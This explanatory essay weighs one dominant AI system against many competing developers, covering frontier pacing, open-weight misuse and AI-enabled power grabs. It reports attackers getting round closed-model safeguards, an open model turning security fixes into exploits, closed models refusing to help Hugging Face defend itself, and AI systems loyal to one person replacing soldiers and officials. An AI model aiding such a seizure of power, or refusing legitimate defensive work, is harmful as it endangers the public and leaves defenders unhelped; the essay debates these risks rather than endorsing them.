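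Governments can also use a lead to proceed more cautiously. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and no one had a clear answer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If China did not slow down, a single wait would use up roughly 30% to 40% of a seven-month lead. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo and his co-authors propose a way around this limit in *AI 2040*, a plan in which the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other.

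### Would one strong system be safer than many?

One reason to fear many uncontrolled systems is that the chance of a catastrophe grows with the number of developers. If each of three developers has a 1% chance a year of releasing a system that causes a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 3% a year. With 100 developers, it is about 63%. Competition may also raise each developer's risk, because developers don't want to lose time on safety tests. Bostrom similarly argues for a singleton mainly because it could prevent dangerous arms races that independent powers might be unable to stop.

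There is some evidence that misuse is a danger. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. A company that runs a closed model can refuse such requests or close an attacker's account, though attackers sometimes get round its safeguards. No one can recall an open-weight model, and the UK AI Security Institute calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

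Naam, whose family lived under a dictatorship in Egypt, fears concentrated power more. He compares AI to the printing press, which Pope Alexander VI wanted to control fully in 1501, and argues that broad access lets people protect themselves. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, for example, safeguards stopped closed models from helping with the defence, so the company used an open GLM model, according to @IT. Naam would also like developers to use each other's AIs to check their own, which requires several independent developers.

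Bostrom recognised the same danger in a singleton: "All the eggs are in one basket." When one country adopts a ruinous system today, its people can leave, other countries can overtake it, and their success can inspire reform, but none of this would work under a bad singleton.

AI could also make power easier to seize. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials who obey, and Bostrom notes that conspirators also have to fear a smaller group of insiders who might overthrow them. If AI systems loyal to one person did the work of the soldiers and officials, both obstacles would be much smaller. Even a large lead over foreign rivals in AI would not protect a democracy from this, because the threat would come from within.

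The two sides differ most on whether a single dangerous system could do irreparable harm before other systems stopped it. The 63% figure is based on the assumption that it could. If defenders' AIs can usually contain an attack, more developers may mean more defenders. Naam expects cyberattacks to get worse in the near term and defence to win in the long term. He says he would reconsider if he believed one AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction.

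Some positions fall in between. Naam considers several competing closed developers much safer than one, even without open models. A lag of a few months between closed and open models also gives defenders time to use the best models to find and fix weaknesses before every attacker has an equivalent. The UK AI Security Institute warns that this lag is getting shorter.

Naam puts the burden of proof on those who want a singleton, because tyranny has killed people for more than a century while the case for runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. That is a fair point about the evidence, but a society that waited for the first runaway system might get its proof too late. Waiting for proof that concentrated power is harmful carries the same risk, since Bostrom thinks a singleton, once formed, might last for ever.
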